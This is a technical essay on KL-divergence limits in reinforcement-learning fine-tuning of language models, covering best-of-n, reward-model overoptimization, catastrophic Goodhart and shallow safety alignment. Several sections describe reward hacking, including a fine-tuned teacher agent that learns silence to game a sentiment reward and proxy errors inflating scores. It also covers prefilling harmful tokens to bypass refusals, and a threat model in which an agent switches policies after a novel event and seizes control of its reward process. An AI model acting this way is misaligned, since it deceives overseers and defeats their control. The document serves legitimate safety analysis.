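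Selecting whole trajectories is straightforward only when the agent controls everything in them, as a language model without tools does. If chance also affects the trajectories, the agent has to select among plans by their expected reward. Keeping only the high-reward trajectories would repeat the mistake of conditioning on good luck, which the agent can't control.

Selecting by fractions, unlike using a fixed price, can also give different results when applied at each step than when applied once to complete outcomes. If a fair coin is tossed twice and the heads are counted, the top half of the complete outcomes consists of two heads and half the outcomes with one head, for an average of 1.5. Taking the top half at each toss always gives two heads. In finance, *expected shortfall* averages the worst fraction of outcomes instead of the best. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From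 Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that applying it step by step gives a different number from applying it once to the total, while the entropic measure gives the same number both ways.

### Best-of-n

The usual approximation to a quantilizer is *best-of-n sampling*. It draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. To find its KL, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of base responses that score below it. Ranks are uniform under the base model, and the highest of n uniform draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average log of that density under best-of-n:

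ln n + (n−1) × E[ln u] = ln n − (n−1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n there. The density never exceeds n, so best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely. It is also an exponential tilt, with ln u as the score and 1/β equal to n − 1.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers took to be exact, is only an upper bound, because ties and repeated responses reduce the KL. For a model that outputs a fair coin toss, the true KL is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. In the two-token model, best-of-22 succeeds 90% of the time with a KL of 1.76 nats, while the formula gives 2.14. If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. That is negligible for long, varied answers but not for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where they found the formula loose at n of about 20.

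With no ties, best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both limit the largest ratio of a response's new probability to its base probability to 10. The quantilizer's output beats a fresh base response 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10, but its KL is 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40. A quantilizer with a KL of 1.40 nats keeps the top 25% of responses and wins 88% of the time. Which method is more cautious therefore depends on whether we want to avoid a large average departure from the base or a large increase in the probability of one rare outcome.

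*Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that either is worth the compute. Keeping the top thousandth gives 6.9 nats of selection but takes about a thousand samples, and the post argues that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its base model only by becoming more dangerous. Selecting among ten candidates at each of ten steps requires as much text as selecting once among ten complete responses, but it raises the bound on the KL from 1.40 nats to 14.0, and a response can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Getting that factor by selecting among complete responses would take ten billion of them. However, the stepwise method needs a score for unfinished text, and how well it works depends on that score.

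Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to selection by blocks of tokens, and report that selecting block by block can reach a similar balance of reward and KL with about a tenth as many candidates. *CoDe* (2025) applies the idea to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps. With N candidates per selection and one selection every B of the T steps, the bound is

(ln N − (N−1)/N) × T/B.

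For N = 10 and 50 steps, that gives 1.4 nats for one selection at the end, 7 nats for a selection every ten steps, and 70 nats for a selection at every step.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such bounds for a dialogue model that picks the best candidate every 16 tokens, scoring candidates on several goals at once. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates per block, the KL is at most 2.9, 9.4, 18.1 and 27.7 nats, about 15 times the bounds for a single selection. From 2 to 16 candidates, the bound grew nearly tenfold, while the reward on the worst-served goal slightly less than doubled, from 0.68 to 1.27. The true KLs may be well below the bounds, so the bounds don't show how much the model moved.

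### Budgets that grow with length

A fixed total budget allows less change per token as responses get longer. For example, a budget of 1.11 nats can raise a fair coin's probability of heads to 73% over ten tosses, but only to 52.4% over a thousand. The alternative is to allow δ nats per token, which gives a response of m tokens a total budget of mδ.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) analyses this kind of budget for a model in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and the reward is a sum of local rewards along the response. Because the budget mδ limits the total KL rather than the KL at each token, all tokens share one price. A backward recursion in the desirability then gives the token probabilities. In a long response, these are nearly fixed for each context until close to the end, where they change because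 little future remains. The price follows from the per-token form of the relation between KL and β derived above, δ = Λ′/β − Λ, where Λ is the long-run growth of the log normalizer per token.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar's main theorem concerns best-of-n with n = exp(mδ), whose KL is also within the budget. As the response length m grows, the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by m, goes to zero. Earlier work had shown this for independent tokens. The undivided KL could still keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than m. At δ = 0.01, a response of 1,000 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 5,000 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. Best-of-n is therefore not a practical substitute for training at these lengths, although Balasundaram and Rameshwar describe it as needing little computation.

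A budget proportional to length holds the average departure per token steady, but it sets no fixed limit on how strongly an agent selects among whole trajectories. At 0.01 nats per token, a million-token run can use up to 10,000 nats.

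## How much reward and how much risk a total KL allows

A total KL of K nats limits how far a policy's expected reward can rise above the base policy's, and how likely the policy can make an event that is rare under the base policy. Both limits hold for any number of steps and any training method.

### The most reward that K nats can add

For every β, a policy's expected reward is at most V_β + βK, and V_β is at most β ln E_π₀[exp(R/β)], with equality in a deterministic environment. Let μ be the base policy's mean reward, and write λ for 1/β. Subtracting μ gives

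gain ≤ K/λ + (1/λ) ln E_π₀[exp(λ(R − μ))].

If the reward is Gaussian under the base policy, with standard deviation σ, the log equals λ²σ²/2. The right side is then K/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ. So

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Two nats can raise the mean reward by at most 2σ, 8 nats by at most 4σ, and 50 nats by at most 10σ. Half a nat is enough for the first σ, but going from 9σ to 10σ takes another 9.5 nats. For a Gaussian reward, exponential tilting reaches the limit exactly, because it shifts the mean by λσ² without changing the spread.

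The proof only requires the log to be *at most* λ²σ²/2, a condition called sub-Gaussianity. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, stresses that no better training algorithm can get past this limit. Exceeding it requires a base policy whose rewards have a larger spread or fatter tails.

Any reward confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the interval's width. For a reward between 0 and 1, the gain is therefore at most √(K/2). In the two-token model at 1 nat, this bound is 0.71, and the best policy gains 0.59. Above 2 nats, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible gain.

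The σ in the formula is the spread of the reward for a whole episode. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each head in a thousand fair tosses, σ is 15.8, and a KL budget of 1.11 nats can add at most 23.6 heads. That would raise the share of heads from 50% to 52.4%, as the same budget did in the earlier coin example.

Reward distributions with fatter tails allow a larger gain in expected reward for the same KL. If the reward is exponentially distributed, the probability of exceeding a threshold falls by only a factor of e for each σ the threshold rises. A KL of 10 nats can then raise the expected reward by 12.6σ, compared with 4.5σ for a Gaussian. Mroueh covers such cases by adding a term proportional to K to the bound.

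### How likely a rare event can become

Take any event, such as the agent deleting a user's files, and suppose it happens with probability p under the base policy and q under the new one. By the chain rule, the total KL is the KL for whether the event happens plus an average KL for everything else, which can't be negative. So

K ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The right side equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most ln 2, and the middle term is never negative, which leaves

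q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For an event with a base probability p of one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8. With a total KL of 2 nats, the event's probability is at most (2 + ln 2)/13.8, or about 20%. At 20 nats the bound exceeds 1, and no tighter bound would help, because 13.8 nats are enough to make the event certain.

Solving the inequality for K numerically gives slightly lower figures, which some policy can actually reach:

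| Base probability | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 2 nats | 5 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 39% | 80% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 18% | 41% | 100% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 20% | 74% |

Reducing an event's probability under the reference policy from one in a million to one in a trillion only about halves the probability that a small KL budget allows. To keep an event that is one in a million under the reference policy below 1%, the total KL would have to stay under 0.08 nats.

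Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the hope that KL regularization will keep very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. The table supports that hope only for budgets well below 1 nat. However, the table shows only what a budget permits. The policy that reaches 18% behaves like the base policy in 82% of episodes and causes the event in the rest, and training does not favor this policy unless the event earns reward.

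A chi-squared budget limits rare actions more tightly than a KL budget. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if an action has a small probability p under the reference policy, the highest probability it can reach shrinks like √p under a fixed chi-squared budget, but only like 1/ln(1/p) under a fixed KL budget. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, a one-in-a-million action can rise to 0.1%, and a one-in-a-trillion action only to one in a million.

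### Pass/fail rewards need at most ln(1/p) nats

Now suppose the event is success, with a reward of 1 for successful responses and 0 for all others. A model that produces only the successful responses, in their base proportions, has a KL of ln(1/p). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model. He proves that it has a lower KL from the base model than any other model that always succeeds, and that the KL-regularized optimum approaches it as β falls to zero.

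At any β, the optimal policy's KL is no larger than the filtered model's. The filtered model has expected reward 1 and KL ln(1/p), so its objective is 1 − β ln(1/p). The optimal policy's objective is at least as high and its expected reward is at most 1, so its KL can't exceed ln(1/p).

In the two-token model, where p is 0.1, this is the 2.30 nats at which the total KL levelled off. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the response. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy's total KL is at most 6.9 nats, whether a solution takes a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Over a hundred thousand tokens, that averages at most 0.00007 nats per token.

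The argument needs a deterministic environment, because in a random one there may be no policy that always succeeds. Suppose an agent can use one of two search engines, which find the answer 50% and 49% of the time, and the base model picks the better one once in a million runs. The base success rate is about 49%, so ln(1/p) is 0.71 nats. At a low enough β, the optimal policy always picks the better engine, which requires a KL of 13.8 nats and raises the success rate by one percentage point.

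### What real training may spend beyond that

A trained model's KL can end up well above ln(1/p) nats even in a deterministic environment, for example if the model settles on a few of the correct answers. Suppose a problem has a million correct responses, each with a base probability of one in a billion. The filtered model keeps all of them and has a KL of 6.9 nats. A model that always writes the same one has a KL of 20.7 nats and the same success rate, so the extra 13.8 nats add no reward.

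Without a KL penalty, the two models score equally. With a small penalty, the filtered model scores higher, but Dymetman argues that this helps little in practice because a real network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly. Among the imperfect models the network can represent, training at a low β favors a slightly higher success rate over variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them correct. One model succeeds 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the base model does. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their KLs from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the repetitive model scores higher on the objective at any β below about 0.064. He offers this mechanism as an explanation for the common finding that training on pass/fail rewards improves single attempts but can leave a model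 solving fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning tended toward solutions closer in KL to the original model, and it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting tracked the KL measured on the new task, with an R² of 0.96, according to Lambert. These results are compatible with Dymetman's account, because reinforcement learning can stay closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does without staying as close as possible.

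Training can also stop short of the optimum. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that under idealized GRPO updates the success rate converges to a level that is above the base rate and depends on both the base rate and the KL coefficient, but real runs make a finite number of updates. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose the next step in two small tasks, resetting the reference model after each of eight rounds. With exact optimization, eight rounds at β = 0.375 would have been equivalent to one round at β = 0.047. The measured behaviour corresponded to a β of about 0.14 on one task and 0.16 on the other.

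Finally, some KL comes from changes unrelated to success, such as a tone or formatting that training happens to reinforce. Anyone who knows the base model's success rate p on a problem can compare ln(1/p) with the measured KL. If the KL is much larger, the model changed much more than success required, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether the excess comes from lost variety, a new style or something worse.

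### Proxy reward and gold reward

The gain bound applies to whatever score training optimizes, which is usually a proxy for the real goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of how optimizing a proxy affects the real goal, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a "true" score that they could query as often as they liked, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the *gold reward*. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

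The proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to √KL at high KL, as one would expect from the Gaussian bound. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, and with a and b as fitted constants, the curves were

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b d),

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b ln d).

The constants differ between the two methods, but in both, a larger proxy gave a smaller b, and so a later and higher peak. The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. By these formulas, the gold reward falls back to its starting level at 4 times the KL of the peak for best-of-n, and at e², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning.

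The gold reward's fall requires proxy errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the reference. Random errors alone can't explain it. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, half of the gain from selection is noise, so the gold reward keeps rising at half the proxy's rate. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as heavily padded answers when the proxy rewards length. In Mroueh's 2024 analysis, overestimation by the proxy also lowers the bound on the gold gain.

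In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so its effect was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also warn against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the peak and to go past it. The KL of best-of-n grows with the log of n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

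The bound σ√(2K) helps to explain this. For a Gaussian reward, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24σ at 5.9 nats, which is 94% of the maximum of 3.44σ. Nearly all of best-of-n's KL therefore goes toward raising the score, whereas much of reinforcement learning's KL may come from changes that don't affect the score. A measured KL gives only an upper limit on how strongly training selected for reward, so a small change that targets the reward can matter more than a large change that doesn't.

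*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the pattern to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. It uses as its gold reward the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

### How much optimization a preference dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but no clean law for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a total KL of K, the gain in gold reward should grow like

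√min(ln M, K).

They derive it from a model in which each possible response has an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction f of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The K in the minimum comes from the bound σ√(2K). The ln M appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2fM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2fM Gaussian draws, which limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2fM)).

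The upper limit is nearly achievable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses gives a full ranking, from which the policy picks the best relevant response. Because √M replaces M inside the log, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2 when the budget and dataset are large.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed model and selected among them by best-of-n or exponential tilting. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any selection strength, then checked how this peak grew with M.

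| Proxy and labels | R² of √(ln M) fit |
|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.991–0.992 |
| 1.7B, noiseless | 0.989 |
| 4B, noiseless | 0.970–0.972 |
| 0.6B and 1.7B, noisy | 0.947–0.963 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse than √(ln M), with an R² of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n. But ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), at 0.990 against 0.992, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, where about a third were flipped. The two fits are close because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the range, and the square root is nearly a straight line there. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the peak grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root.

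Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow like ln(fM). With less KL, the policy leaves some of the available reward unused, and with more it risks optimizing the proxy's errors. 300,000 comparisons would support about 12.6 nats if every response were relevant to every prompt (f = 1), but about 8 if only one in a hundred were (f = 0.01). Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the supported KL. At f = 1, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 22%.

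I would not use these as settings for a training run, because nobody knows f for a real dataset. The advice is also about the KL at which the peak occurs, but the fits test only the peak's height. Finally, the experiments used best-of-n sampling and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same proxy reward, so a KL budget that suits best-of-n could stop training too early.

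### When the tails are heavy

All of this assumed that very high rewards are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL regularization can fail badly when they are not. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small total KL.

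The proof uses a policy that very rarely produces an enormous reward. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for any t above 1. Rewards above 10,000 have a base probability of one in a trillion and average 15,000. A policy that produces them once in a thousand episodes, and otherwise follows the base policy, raises expected reward by about 15 with a total KL of 0.02 nats. If the policy instead produces rewards above a billion once in a million episodes, expected reward rises by about 1,500 with a total KL of 0.00005 nats.

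The rare-event bound still holds here and the event stays rare, but the reward grows faster than the probability shrinks. In the soft Bellman recursion, the average of exp(R/β) is infinite for every β, so the soft value is infinite and no KL penalty coefficient is large enough to constrain the policy.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed but the utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL from the base policy must have almost the same expected utility as the base policy. If its proxy reward is huge, nearly all of the increase is therefore error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

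If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of a utility that has no upper limit, they show that lowering β raises the true utility without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of utility but errs only on middling responses. Strong selection for the proxy then returns middling responses whose errors inflate their proxy scores.

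The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that optimizing with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL. They worry more about methods that cap the KL or adjust β to hit a target, because the easiest way to raise the proxy further is then to make rare errors more extreme.

A bounded reward removes the problem, since the gain is then at most √(K/2) times the width of the reward's range. Pass/fail rewards are already bounded, and other rewards can be clipped, but clipping erases real differences between extreme values. If a trading agent's profits and losses are clipped, for example, a ruinous loss gets the same reward as any other loss past the limit.

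### When the Gaussian assumption is reasonable

A Gaussian reward distribution is plausible when the reward is the sum of many small, roughly independent contributions. Kwa and colleagues found that reward-model scores for 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model were approximately normal. Scores for random token sequences were also roughly normal for one reward model, but the result was ambiguous for another. They then searched for sequences that would get undeservedly high scores from a reward model. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it in 1% of responses would take 13.4 nats of KL and raise the average score by about 0.02.

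Aouad and colleagues found that the gold rewards for four prompts were clearly not Gaussian. All four distributions were skewed in the safe direction, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

Sample size limits how far such tests apply, because a policy with a KL of K nats can concentrate on responses that make up a fraction e^(−K) of the base policy's output. A sample of 16,000 responses therefore covers the tail only up to roughly 9.7 nats. At 20 nats, the relevant responses are rarer than one in 400 million, and a Gaussian fit to the sample is an extrapolation. For an unbounded reward model, I'd trust σ√(2K) up to a KL of about the log of the number of responses checked. Beyond that, I'd treat it as a guess.

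### A million-token run

Suppose a training report gives a KL of 0.001 nats per token. For a single token this is nearly negligible, enough to move a fair coin from 50% to 52.2% heads. Over a response of 1,000 tokens it adds up to 1 nat, which only guarantees that an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy stays below 10%.

An agent that writes a million tokens in one run has a total KL of 1,000 nats at the same rate. Its gain is at most about 45σ, where σ is the spread of the reward for whole runs. The rare-event bound doesn't protect against any event with a base probability above e^(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which includes every event that anyone could plausibly worry about. The run may still be harmless, because those nats may have gone into a million small changes of style, but the per-token figure doesn't guarantee that.

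The base probability must also be computed over the whole run. If the base policy takes some harmful action with probability one in a billion at each token, about one in a thousand million-token runs will contain it. By the table above, a total KL of 2 nats could raise that fraction to 39%. Even keeping the whole run to 2 nats would require an average of 0.000002 nats per token, which is the KL between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.1% of the time.

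## How a budget is spent across steps, and why a small total can still do harm

How tightly a total KL budget limits a rare event depends on how likely the event is under the base policy. A language model's base policy is usually trained to imitate human writing, and it may be far more likely to take some actions than the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that this is true of even an ideal imitator in unfamiliar situations. An agent can then come close to the highest possible reward with a total KL that doesn't grow with the length of the run.

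### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Training an imitator keeps the KL of the people from the imitator small, but the KL that limits the agent runs in the other direction. Suppose people never delete a certain file, and the imitator deletes it with probability 1%. The KL of the people from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, but an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the people.

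A *Bayesian imitator* predicts a demonstrator's actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses. Every observed action shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it best. Cohen and colleagues use an idealized version called Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's starting weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

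An imitator might have just two hypotheses about a demonstrator. Under the first, the demonstrator never presses a red button. Under the second, the demonstrator behaves the same way until a bell rings for the first time, and then presses the button at every step. The imitator gives the second hypothesis a weight of 0.001. A million observed actions without a bell leave that weight unchanged, because both hypotheses predicted every action equally well. When the bell rings, the imitator presses the button with probability 0.001. If it does press, it treats its own press as an observation of the demonstrator. This rules out the first hypothesis, so the imitator is then certain to keep pressing.

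An agent that always presses the button after the bell has a KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at the first press and zero at every later one, so the total is 6.9 nats whether it presses for ten steps or ten million. If the real demonstrator would never press the button, the agent's KL from the demonstrator is infinite.

The proof applies this construction to every hypothesis at once:

1. Pick an event E that has never happened, and a policy π* whose expected reward is close to the maximum.
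2. Rewrite each program as "behave as before until E happens, then follow π*".
3. If the rewriting adds Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, the rewritten programs together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of all the weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it.

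The log ratio of any sequence is then at most Δ ln 2, so the total KL of π* is also at most Δ ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per added bit. The printed theorem states a looser limit. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent follows π*.

The added bits describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code. The actions of π* may be intricate, but the instruction to search for a policy that earns more than the target is short. The description of the target is the hardest part to interpret, because the program needs the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. If that probability is 2^(−1,000,000), stating the product to within 0.1% takes a little over 30 bits. This part of the description grows roughly logarithmically with the length of the history.

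An agent can copy the base policy, at zero KL, until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then switch to a different policy with its whole budget unused. More training data helps very little, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. For example, the arrival of step one trillion is unprecedented until it happens, and it takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of data.

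The theorem doesn't give a usable number for any real system, because nobody can run Solomonoff induction and the fixed code might take hundreds of bits. At 500 bits, the limit would be 347 nats, which is far above the budgets in most fine-tuning experiments but well below the 1,000 nats of the earlier million-token run. The argument therefore matters most for long-running agents. It also implies harm only if nearly maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be harmful when a capable agent could permanently raise its reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

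### A teacher that falls silent

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, and the same model wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

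They first tried a fixed weight on the KL penalty but could not find one that worked. With a low weight, the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, and with a high weight the agent never started to improve. They then built a hard KL budget into the network. At each token, one output sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the network mixes its own token distribution with the base model's so that the KL from the base model matches that amount.

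With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty message, the student sent an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the episode. It used most of its KL budget on the first few messages, and staying silent afterwards took very little. With 10 nats, the agent could not stay silent reliably, but it used nearly all of its budget moving toward silence.

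Once silence has begun, continuing it uses little of the KL budget, because the base model continues whatever pattern is already in the text. Suppose it writes an empty message with probability 1% at first, 50% after one empty message, and 95% after two or more. Thirty empty messages in a row then use 6.7 nats, of which the first uses 4.6. If the probability stayed at 1% throughout, they would use 138 nats.

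When GPT-3.5-turbo judged pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. It also usually rated the base model's teacher as more complex and unpredictable. Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to selecting one conversation in about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers answers a student with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model that imitates it.

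They then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Empty messages were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of total KL, not KL per token.

The evidence is limited to one toy task, one base model and one automated judge. There were three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The network's design also favours early use of the budget. Before training, it uses one sixteenth of what remains at each token, so half is gone after about 11 tokens. The early peak in KL is therefore weak evidence by itself. The low KL of the later silence and the result with longer episodes are more informative. The experiment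 also doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal.

### Where fine-tuned models differ from their base models

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known token-by-token measurement of how safety training changes a model. It compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests and found that the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

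Refusals show how the opening of an answer can determine the rest. The Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers. When Qi and colleagues made the *base* model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead started the chat models' answers with a growing number of tokens from a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

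The KL curve that Qi and colleagues measured shows that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. It doesn't show how the chat model's total KL is divided across steps, because that total is an average over the chat model's own responses. Qi and colleagues measured the curve along harmful answers written by another model, which the chat model would almost never write itself.

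This happens partly because a model that always refuses at once never visits the states where a harmful answer has already begun, so training doesn't correct its behaviour there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a second reason. If a base model's later tokens are almost determined by its earlier ones, the training gradient at late positions is small. Training can also spread the KL across the whole response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports a high KL throughout the response on safety data and a low one on general data.

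Training on mathematics problems also barely changes a model's predictions at most tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using responses the trained versions generated. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly near the end, where answers need formatting, but large ones also appeared sporadically in between. The team measured them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. This shows where the models differ, but the values can't be added up to get the total KL, because each is capped at about 0.69 nats.

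The team then generated responses with the base model, substituting the trained model's tokens only where the two models clearly differed. For the less-changed version, about 38 replacements per response raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Matching the other version, which reached 44%, took about 280. Accuracy rose steadily with each replacement. At the positions that changed, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's three most likely.

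Some methods depart further from the base model. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training gradients concentrate on low-probability tokens, and that excluding them from training worsens the results. The method in *Rebellious Student* (2026) makes tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the model's most likely token over ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. Raising the probability of one such token to 1 takes at least 6.9 nats of KL.

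*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper peak, with the KL highest at the first two tokens and small afterwards. Starting the base model Olmo-3-7B with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, a change that by itself requires a KL of only 0.68 nats.

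In these studies, fine-tuning changes a few positions much more than the rest, usually including the opening. The studies differ on how much the opening matters. Wang and colleagues recovered most of the gain with two tokens, while the Qwen team needed dozens or hundreds spread over the response, possibly because the models and problem sets were different. Even when KL peaks at the start, most of the total may come later. If the later tokens of a 6,700-token response averaged only 0.001 nats each, they would add about 6.7 nats, roughly ten times the minimum KL that the change in the opening requires.

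Agents that use tools or play games may follow a different pattern. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reason at length before each short action, with actions making up only about 3–15% of the tokens. In a box-pushing puzzle, how much the reward varied between attempts was correlated with a reference model's uncertainty at the action tokens, but not with its uncertainty at the reasoning tokens. This suggests that rewards in such runs are decided at the action tokens, but it isn't a measurement of KL.

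Small, well-placed changes can thus redirect a whole response, as they did in the silent-teacher experiment. The changes in that experiment mostly produced what the trainers wanted, so we can infer little from a low total KL about whether a change is good or bad.

### Other divergences, and the case for KL

Limiting total variation instead of KL is even less safe, as Cohen and colleagues prove. Moving 1% of probability onto an action uses the same amount of the budget whether the base policy takes that action often or never. The best policy therefore raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions. With a total-variation budget of 0.01, an agent can follow the reward-maximizing plan in 1% of episodes, even if a perfectly trustworthy base policy would never do so.

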